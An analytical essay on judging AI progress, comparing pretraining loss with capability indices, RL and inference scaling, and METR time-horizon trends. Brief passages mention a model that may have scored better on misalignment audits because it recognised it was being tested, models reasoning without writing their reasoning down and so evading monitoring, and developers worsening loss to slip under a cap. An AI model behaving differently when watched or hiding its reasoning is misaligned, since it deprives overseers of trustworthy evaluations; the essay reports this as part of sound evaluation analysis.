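Developers can also easily make loss worse, on purpose or by convenient accident. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to text that does occur, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but Kaplan lists subtler methods, such as changing how the training run winds down or adding other training goals, which could worsen the loss without weakening the model after RL. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing. Making a model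 look weak on a broad capability index would mean selling a worse product or lying about the results.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards RL. They could take a smaller, cheaper base model and train it much harder, or even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit would not apply. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous, because Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments and heavy training can amplify a mistake in any of them into bad behaviour. As partial evidence, 机器之心 reports misalignment scores from Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models. The scores, where lower is better, fall steadily as the base model gets stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak support, because there are only four models and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may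 have behaved better because it recognised the test. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining also has a danger, because it lets models do more without writing their reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor.

It is unclear how much a cap would slow progress. If Ivanov's open-weight results carry over to the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and the shift Kaplan predicts would make the effect smaller. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for RL and other later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the cap was in force, then jump ahead as soon as somebody lifted or broke it. They still favour the proposal as one part of a broader agreement, since a partial slowdown gives some extra time. Pachocki had also acknowledged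 the gap outside pretraining and had asked for measurements besides loss. So the two chief scientists disagree more about how much to rely on loss than about whether it is sufficient.

Their exchange supports measuring each axis separately, but not treating any one of them as a measure of overall progress. Kaplan needed both each model's loss and its overall score to show that loss misses the gains from RL. If a cap did push developers towards RL, an overall score alone would not reveal the shift, because capability could keep rising. Kaplan therefore wants to keep loss as an early warning, since developers can measure it before RL begins, and to add broad capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Someone who declared an AI plateau in 2024 because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat would have missed the gains from RL,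 as would a regulator who blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3 on the basis of loss.

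## The argument for judging overall capability

Someone who had watched only what the best systems could do would have avoided both of those mistakes. The argument for judging AI this way has three premises:

1. The effects of AI on work, security and science depend on what systems can do, whichever input produced the ability.
2. Developers move their spending to the axis with the best return, so low spending or slow gains on one axis may reflect a choice.
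3. Researchers can measure overall capability well enough to detect a plateau.
4. Therefore people should judge AI progress by overall capability, and a wall on one axis does not count as a plateau.

If an AI system can break into a bank's network, the bank has the same problem whether the system learned the skill in pretraining or in RL. CFG compared AI in late 2024 to the car industry about fifteen years earlier, when the environmental gains from better combustion engines had slowed but the first hybrids and electric cars were arriving. A city forecasting its air quality needed to know the emissions of all the cars on its roads, and a chart of combustion engine efficiency would have misled it.

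Premise 1 needs a qualification about price, since a system that solves a problem for ten cents will change more workplaces than one that solves it for $1,000. CFG also expected the change of method to make the future pace of progress less certain, so forecasters have a reason to track the inputs even if a bank or a city can ignore them.

### Slow growth by choice

Suppose $100 million of pretraining adds 10 points to a capability index, just as it did last year, and a new kind of RL adds 15 points for the same money. A sensible developer will spend the next $100 million on RL. Pretraining then adds no points that year, although its returns have not changed.

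A real decline in pretraining can cause the same shift. If $100 million of pretraining now adds only 3 points and RL adds 5, the developer will again choose RL. Someone who sees only where the money went can't tell these cases apart. The difference shows up in total yearly progress, which on the same budget rises from 10 points to 15 in one case and falls to 5 in the other.

Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model, and that it performed well. Critics had taken its absence as a sign that scaling had failed. According to the report, Anthropic kept Opus in-house to produce training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet improved significantly without costing much more to run, so Anthropic had little commercial reason to sell Opus. Outsiders could not test Opus, so they have to take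 this account on trust. If it is right, a large training run was useful even though the resulting model would not appear on a chart of released models.

Training compute can also fall without a drop in capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and was trained with around five times as much compute.

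However, a defender of scaling could use the argument from choice to explain away any disappointing axis by saying that developers preferred another one. The argument is useful only if it leads to a prediction, for example that a developer who goes back to the neglected axis will get roughly the old return. OpenAI's faster progress in pretraining in 2026 is at best partial support for that prediction, because better training recipes may have produced it.

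Patel and colleagues also cite spending on data centres, such as the 400,000 chips that Amazon was preparing for Anthropic at an estimated cost of $6.5 billion. The spending shows that the buyers believed in scaling, but they could have been wrong. They could also use most of the chips for RL or inference, so it is poor evidence about pretraining.

### When clock speeds stopped rising

Patel and colleagues compare the people who announced a wall in 2024 to computer enthusiasts in 2004. For about thirty years, processors had gained much of their speed from a rising clock rate, the number of cycles a chip completes each second. Smaller transistors needed less power, so engineers could pack more of them onto a chip and run them faster. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the 2000s, and power became the key constraint (Hennessy, 2020).

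*The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004) described the slowdown in processor clock speeds as it happened. Intel reached 2 GHz in August 2001, and on the earlier trend it would have been selling 10 GHz chips by early 2005. Instead, its chips had reached about 3.4 GHz, and it had just abandoned plans for a 4 GHz chip. But the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and manufacturers used them to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Specialised chips followed. David Patterson, a computer architect, said standard microprocessors had improved by only 3% in one year, but he expected machine-learning chips to improve even faster than Moore's law.

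A critic who said in 2004 that clock speeds had hit a wall was right, but it was a mistake to conclude from this that computing had stopped improving. Sutter also said that clock speeds had hit a wall, and in the same article he expected total throughput to keep growing for years. This part of the comparison supports judging AI progress by overall capability.

The comparison works less well for programs that have to do one thing at a time. If 90% of a program's work can run in parallel and 10% cannot, 16 cores make it about 6.4 times faster. No number of cores can make it more than ten times faster, because the remaining 10% still takes the same amount of time. This is Amdahl's law, which in Hennessy's account ended the "easy" multicore era. A program with no parallel parts gains nothing from extra cores. Sutter and Larus (2005) warned that existing desktop programs might even run slightly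 slower on the new chips, because each core would be simpler and have a lower clock speed.

*The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023) found that firms whose software was poorly suited to multicore chips benefited much less from later improvements in hardware. This poses a difficulty for Premise 1, because the total computing power a firm could buy rose every year, but the benefit depended on the source of the increase. The same thing may be happening with AI in tasks whose answers software can't easily check. Epoch AI found an acceleration on measures that mostly test mathematics and programming, and it warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

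Patel and colleagues went further and predicted that AI's combined scaling law would continue as Moore's law had for over fifty years. The history of chips shows only that one axis can take over from another. When the speed of airliners levelled off, however, no other axis took over. Pretraining may also be a poor match for clock speed, since OpenAI's pretraining loss has already started falling faster again.

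### How Epoch AI builds its index

Premise 3 requires a measure that works for both weak and strong models, and single benchmarks don't work for both. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition-style problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. GSM8K can therefore show little improvement beyond GPT-4, and FrontierMath would barely distinguish GPT-4 from a far weaker model.

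The ECI joins such tests into a single scale. Epoch AI compares it to chess ratings, which can apply to puzzles as well as players. A player who solves hard puzzles gets a high rating, and so does a puzzle that strong players fail to solve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's ability (its ECI score), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39%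 to 59% on WeirdML.

Epoch AI has only the scores, so it must infer the abilities, difficulties and slopes from them. The following example uses three invented models and two invented benchmarks, and assumes for simplicity that both slopes are 0.1.

1. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
2. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark. The formula gives 88% when α(C − D) is 2, so B is 20 points above the benchmark and therefore 20 points above A.
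3. B scores only 12% on the hard benchmark. That corresponds to −2, so the hard benchmark is 20 points above B.
4. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so it is also 20 points above B, and 40 points above A.
5. These steps give only the gaps between models. If we set A at 130, then B is at 150 and C at 170.

A and C were never scored on the same test, but B connects them. In practice, the slopes are also unknown and the scores never agree perfectly, so Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. It publishes an average and a 90% range for each model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute, so it doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

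Ho and colleagues fitted an earlier version of the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, one ability number per model accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores. The upward trend doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks. When they refitted the index 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year on the paper's original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the refits gave between 0.43 and 0.64.

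The index was less reliable for detecting a change of pace. In simulated data with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But when the simulated speed had not changed, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. If the speed doubled in 20 periods out of 100 and the method caught every one, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so three alarms in five would be wrong. Ho and colleagues recommend combining the method with other evidence. They tested only accelerations, but a search for slowdowns would probably have similar trouble.

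### "No good y-axis"

Most claims about plateaus are about rates of improvement, which only make sense if a point on the scale always represents the same amount of capability. According to a 2026 argument, general AI capability has "no good y-axis" in this sense. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but how much better depends partly on assumptions that the scores can't settle.

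One such assumption is the S-shaped curve in the formula. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark, then 73%, 88% and 95% in successive years. On the ECI's curve these are three equal steps, so progress is steady. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the real scores about equally well. On the straight line the steps are 23, 15 and 7 points, so progress has slowed by more than two-thirds. The results differ less with many overlapping benchmarks, because a model near the top of one benchmark will often be in the middle of another. The choice of curve therefore probably matters more for the gaps between neighbouring models than for the shape of a chart covering several years.

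Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the ECI. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the task length that METR measures. At that rate, a steady gain of 10 points a year would be a straight line on the ECI but a fourfold increase in task length each year. I don't think we could ever tell from the scores that either is the true measure of capability.

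The other part of the objection is that people choose benchmarks in response to models. Test designers want to distinguish between current models, and Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Reasoning models arrived around the same time as many new tests of those skills, so part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from the tests. The slope in the formula is meant to correct for tests that magnify small differences, but this works only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. If they don't, a real slowdown could also go unnoticed, because the index might keep climbing as each new batch of tests exaggerated smaller and smaller improvements.

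Using random subsets doesn't resolve this objection, because they all come from the same pool of tests. Ho and colleagues checked whether models do better on benchmarks that developers like to report. The difference was 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress, and was not statistically significant. This is some reassurance that developers are not just training for particular tests, but the pool as a whole may still favour the skills that happen to be improving.

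WeirdML was the only one of four measures on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. It is also a single benchmark, so newer and harder tests can't distort its trend. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL training at its unusual format, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. That is plausible, but WeirdML would also be expected to show no acceleration if changes in the tests caused the acceleration on the other measures. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it is hard to choose between the explanations.

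### Uneven progress across fields

Even with a perfect scale, a single number can hide a plateau in a particular field. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An index that gave more weight to images could therefore rank the same models in a different order.

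Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, it scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The separate versions can show a sudden jump in one field, or a family of models that is unusually strong there, but not a lasting difference in pace, such as mathematics improving twice as fast as everything else for years.

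*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. The four estimates predicted held-out scores better than a single number did. For late August 2026, they put the best models above every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, about level with a skilled generalist on long practical tasks, and still below experts on abstract puzzles.

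The four-ability version had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to add assumptions, including that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Enough contrary scores can override this assumption, but the estimates rely on it where scores are missing. No frontier model had taken the older question-answering tests that define the fourth ability, so the newest models' estimates for that ability come mostly from the assumption. The researchers left that ability out of their forecasts. Relying on this assumption is still a serious weakness when looking for a plateau, because it biases the estimates toward improvement where there is little evidence.

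### Which plateau claims survive

Suppose we replace the ECI with any other scale that keeps the models in the same order. If no new model beats the record on the ECI, none will beat it on the new scale, so a claim that progress has completely stopped would still hold. So would a claim about how long a record stood. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) highlights GPT-4's record run at the top of the ECI, and that run would be just as long on the new scale. A claim that no model reached the level of some named system by a given date would also still hold.

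Claims about slowdowns are more fragile. Ivanov's figure for the frontier is 16.6 ECI points a year. If 5 points still double the length of task a model can handle, and the best model starts the first year at one-hour tasks, it ends the year at ten-hour tasks, a gain of nine hours. The table shows three possibilities for the second year.

| ECI points gained in second year | Change from first year | Hours gained in second year | Change from first year |
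|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −52% | 20.3 | +126% |
| 4 | −76% | 7.4 | −18% |
| 0 | −100% | 0 | −100% |

With a gain of 8 points, progress has halved on the ECI but more than doubled in hours. A gain of 4 points would be a plateau on the ECI but only a mild slowdown in hours. An employer can reasonably care about hours, so anyone who predicts that AI will improve "far more slowly" has to say on which scale. A slowdown that was clear on both scales would be much harder to dismiss.

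Even whether AI appears to have stopped improving may depend on how an index weights different fields, as it would if only mathematics were improving. If the best systems have stopped improving in every field, no choice of weights will show progress. But requiring every field to stop is a very demanding standard for a plateau, and it makes the opposite claim too easy, because people can say AI is still advancing if a single field is improving. To deny an overall plateau convincingly, they should be able to point to gains in several fields, including some where software can't check the answers.

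## When a stalled axis holds back the others

A wall on one axis leads to an overall plateau only if the other axes fail to make up the shortfall. Suppose capability is some function F(P, R, I) of the contributions from pretraining (P), RL training (R) and inference (I). How much a stall in P would hold back capability depends on how F combines the three.

### Adding, multiplying and bottlenecks

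The numbers in this example are invented. Pretraining, RL and inference each start at 2 and would normally rise by 1 a year. Here, pretraining stays at 2 while the other two keep rising at that rate.

| How the inputs combine | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3 without the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| They multiply | 8 | 18 | 32 | 50 | 125 |
| The weakest one sets the result | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

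If the inputs add, capability rises by 2 a year instead of 3, so the stall slows progress by a third. If they multiply, progress also continues, but by the third year capability is only 40% of what it would have been, because weak pretraining reduces the value of every later gain in RL and inference. A stall on one axis stops progress completely only in the bottleneck case.

A bottleneck may take time to show up in overall capability. If pretraining had stalled at 4 instead of 2, the weakest input would still have risen from 2 to 3 to 4, and then stayed there. Overall capability would have grown normally for two years and then suddenly stopped. So the progress of 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely falling, shows only that pretraining was not yet the weakest input, and does not rule out a bottleneck.

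Two people who plot the same scores on different scales would agree about a complete stop, but they could disagree about whether the axes' effects add or multiply, because logarithms turn a product into a sum.

### How pretraining changes the return to RL

To find out how two axes combine, researchers have to vary both, which is far too expensive with frontier models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did it with chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it got every move of the solution right, and 0 otherwise. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the scores roughly followed

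score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute used for RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10^20 FLOPs. The first term, f(L), is the score after C_ref of RL compute, and it was higher for models with lower loss. The slope g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

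The value of g rose with the number of pretraining tokens (the correlation with the logarithm of T was 0.84). If the effects of pretraining and RL simply added, g would be the same for every model. The effects look more like they multiply, at least on the scale of puzzle scores. To take invented numbers again, a tenfold increase in RL might add 5 points to a lightly pretrained model and 8 to a heavily pretrained one. A developer whose pretraining has stalled at the lighter level still gets the 5 points but misses the other 3. Pretraining does not look like a strict bottleneck, because RL kept raising scores while pretraining stayed fixed.

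One result does point towards a bottleneck. RL mainly raised the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When Shen and colleagues gave the larger models 16 attempts at each puzzle, further RL barely changed the chance that at least one would succeed, and more pretraining often helped more. Much of the RL made models more reliable at puzzles they could already sometimes solve. On hard puzzles, though, it also raised the probability of correct moves that the model had previously given less than a 5% chance, along with some wrong ones.

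The formula's straight line cannot go on forever, because no score exceeds 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead fits RL gains with an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling. Shen and colleagues could estimate such a ceiling only for their 20-million-parameter model, because their other runs were too short. That ceiling was higher when the pretraining loss was lower. If frontier models work the same way, stalled pretraining would first reduce the gains from RL and eventually cap them.

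It is far from certain that the pattern in the chess experiment holds at frontier scale. The same pattern appeared when Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text, which is reassuring, but frontier training runs can use about a million times as much compute as the largest RL runs in the chess experiment.

### Exchange rates between axes

Developers can partly replace one axis with another. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives an example from games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue searched more than a hundred million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo used trained networks to pick out promising moves, and it reached superhuman strength at Go, a more complex game, while examining far fewer positions.

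In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tried to measure this trade for language models. The study came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed banning training runs above 10^24 FLOPs. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by estimated training compute, sorted their public test results by the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOPs scored 70% with 111,300 tokens. Models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score.

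Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 10^1.4, or about 25, times the inference compute. But the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or 10^1.16. Both figures are within the range of 10 to 100 that earlier researchers estimated, and given how rough the data are, that range is probably safer to quote.

If the inputs multiply, one would expect a fixed exchange rate between multiples. If capability were P × I, a developer could make up for a tenfold cut in P with a tenfold increase in I, wherever they started. If one input were a bottleneck, no amount of the other could replace it, so there would be no exchange rate. The data partly fit both patterns. Over a middle range, more tokens made up for less training. Past some number of tokens, scores stopped rising, and models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget.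 So a developer whose training has stalled can make further progress by increasing inference for a while, but apparently not indefinitely. The useful number of tokens has grown over time on most of the tests, which moves that limit further out.

The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and trained the larger with about nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of tool use.

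The 10^1.4 figure comes from one score on one benchmark, and for most closed models the training compute is an outsider's estimate. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, so some of their advantage may come from better algorithms. Ruiloba Portilla did not study having a model make repeated attempts and a program pick the best answer, the method with which o1 scored 93% on the AIME. The flattening therefore applies to longer reasoning in ordinary test runs and may not apply to every way of using more inference.

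In October 2025, Toby Ord compared scaling RL with scaling inference, using two charts OpenAI published with o1. On these charts, 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times the RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. On a later OpenAI chart that included o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which fits this estimate fairly well.

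By this rule, ten times the RL compute improves performance about as much as three times the inference compute. Ord checked it by comparing o1 with its successor o3, which had about ten times as much RL training, and found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. Ord then combined the rule with estimates that 100 times the pretraining compute helps about as much as 1,000 times the inference compute, and concluded that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times the RL compute.

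This is a clever use of very little data. The charts come from one company and cover one mathematics exam. The last step also bases one rough estimate on another, so the figure of a million could easily be off by a factor of ten or more. The comparison measures only the gains from more compute with a given RL method and leaves out any gains from a better method or better training tasks.

By Ord's own account, most of the improvement from the first base models to the first reasoning models came from reasoning that was about 30 times longer, and RL enabled the models to use that extra length. Giving a base model 30 times as many tokens without RL training would not have produced the same gain. So RL could yield little improvement per unit of additional compute and still have been necessary for most of the gains from inference.

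### Catching up from a low base

RL brought a lot of progress despite this poor exchange rate because developers started with almost no RL compute. Ord estimates that by October 2025 they had increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would raise that total about a millionfold.

This is the argument that RL gave a one-time gain, and an invented example shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a developer's total training compute grows fourfold a year, and RL's share of it rises from 1% to 50% in two years. RL compute then grows about 28-fold a year. After that, RL's share can at most double, so in the long run RL compute can grow only fourfold a year, like the total. Measured in tenfold steps, its growth falls from 1.45 steps a year to 0.6, so RL still contributes, but at about 40% of its former pace. Only the extra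 growth while RL catches up with pretraining is a one-time gain.

The early record fitted this quite well. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated that METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 before that. Large increases in RL had brought somewhat faster progress, but no very large jumps.

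The argument also implies a slowdown once RL has caught up. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that the other leading companies were not far off. But according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's November 2026 update has the time horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Either the slowdown has not come, or something else has more than made up for it. Better RL methods might have done so. Better pretraining might have too, because if the chess result carries over, the stronger base models of 2026 would have gained more from each tenfold increase in RL.

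### Two S-curves, and what happened next

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, put a similar idea into a formula that gave dates. They wrote METR's time horizon as

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

where b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. Both follow S-curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. At its inflection point, each curve has reached half its final height. Because reasoning multiplies base ability, a new burst of growth in r can hide the flattening of b. Total growth may look steadily exponential for years even though each part is on its way to a ceiling.

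Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, the latest from November 2025. In this fit, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026, then headed for a plateau. A simpler fit with a single S-curve put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. They presented this as a plausible alternative to the exponential, not a firm forecast, and expected the plateau only if no breakthrough as important as reasoning came along.

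METR's later measurements were well above both curves. The 2025 figures up to GPT-5 are in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and those for the two Claude models are in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | METR published its measurement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
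| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The single S-curve fared worst. If it was at half its final height in June 2025, when the best models managed tasks of one and a half to two hours, its ceiling was three to four hours. Opus 4.5 had passed that before the paper came out. Opus 4.6 followed about two weeks after the paper, and even the bottom of its very wide confidence interval (5.3 to 66 hours) was above the ceiling.

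If the time horizon doubles every seven months from GPT-5's result, as in METR's older trend, it reaches just under seven hours in early July 2026. On the two-part curve, reasoning was then slightly past half its final height. If base ability was nearly flat, the total could therefore at most double, to roughly 13 hours, compared with about 40 hours in a working week.

These horizons are uncertain. From May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In the January version of its task suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The November update added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still say capabilities are getting harder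 to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3 gives about 17 hours, which is still above the curve's ceiling. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Such forecasts are fragile, according to METR's page, because the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and small differences in data that cover only that side can produce wildly different ceilings. The reasoning curve has this problem, since its estimated inflection point was almost seven months after the last model in the data. Ge and colleagues also fitted the single curve to the horizons themselves rather than to their logarithms, so the newest few models determined nearly all of the fit. Missing a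 one-minute horizon by half is an error of 30 seconds, while missing a two-hour horizon by 10% is an error of 12 minutes, which counts 576 times as much once squared.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. Someone could defend the two-part forecast by calling this a breakthrough, which might satisfy the paper's condition. But such a breakthrough would also mean that base models still had much room to improve, whereas the fit had put their fastest growth in 2024.

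The time-horizon scale could create a false acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had time horizons within this 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the rapid growth that followed them, which Ge and colleagues credited to reasoning, may have come from the scale. The growth of 2026 occurred well above that range.

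METR's time horizon mostly covers tasks that software can check, which are also the easiest to use for RL. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. On work like this, the RL input may already be close to stalled, and it could be a bottleneck there even if the inputs multiply in coding. An experiment like the chess one could test this, but it would need a reliable way to score the answers.

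## What pretraining loss and capability scores show from 2022 to 2026

For most of the dispute, people outside the leading companies had to judge pretraining from leaks, user impressions and guesses about compute. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models on 22 November 2026, and on 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve along with scores on its capability index. Outsiders can use these figures to check whether pretraining loss and overall capability change at different rates. They did at OpenAI, where capability rose for more than two years while the loss barely changed. When the loss began to fall steeply in early 2026, capability at first kept rising at roughly the same pace as before.

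### What the two companies measured

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models, which had been through pretraining but no RL. It tested them all on the same code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). As Mowshowitz reads the chart, GPT-5.2 was still at nearly the same level as GPT-4 almost three years later. Loss then fell below 0.8 in 2026, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November.

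Cotra and Denain fitted their two rates, 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year after it, without the internal model. The slower rate averages over an uneven period. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, about as much as 0.022 a year would produce from 2022 to early 2026. So between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 the curve was even flatter than the fitted line, except for GPT-4.5, which reached 0.876 in February 2025. Mowshowitz puts GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at a similar level to GPT-4.5. If that is right, OpenAI's later releases took 14 months to return to a loss the company had already reached, and nearly all of the decline to new lows came after that.

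Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to its unreleased models of autumn 2026. Nobody can tell from the two charts which company's models predict text better, because each company used its own data and units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Some programs are more predictable than others, and the two companies split text into tokens differently.

Kaplan's post treats the slopes as comparable even though the levels are not. The slopes are only roughly comparable, because the units affect them too. If one company's software splits a program into 30% more tokens, both its loss per token and the yearly fall in that loss come out 23% smaller. The date when a curve bends doesn't depend on the units, so comparing those dates is safer.

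### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan's post also sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) tabulates the values, and *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives the same ones. The last column adds Epoch AI's scores on the ECI, a separate scale. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common nickname for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

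| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | close to 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | close to 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | close to 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 | 141.8 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and AECI rose by 22 points. The loss fell fourteen times as much from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, by 0.028, but AECI rose by 10 points. The three Sonnets gained 10 AECI points in eight months with almost no change in loss.

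Kaplan used these pairs to argue against relying on loss to limit AI development, and the index belongs to Kaplan's own company, Anthropic, so its design might favour that argument. Epoch AI has no such stake, and its scores put OpenAI's four models in the same order with gaps of similar size. Its 90% ranges for GPT-4.5 (134.9 to 139.4) and o3 (145.3 to 148.5) don't overlap.

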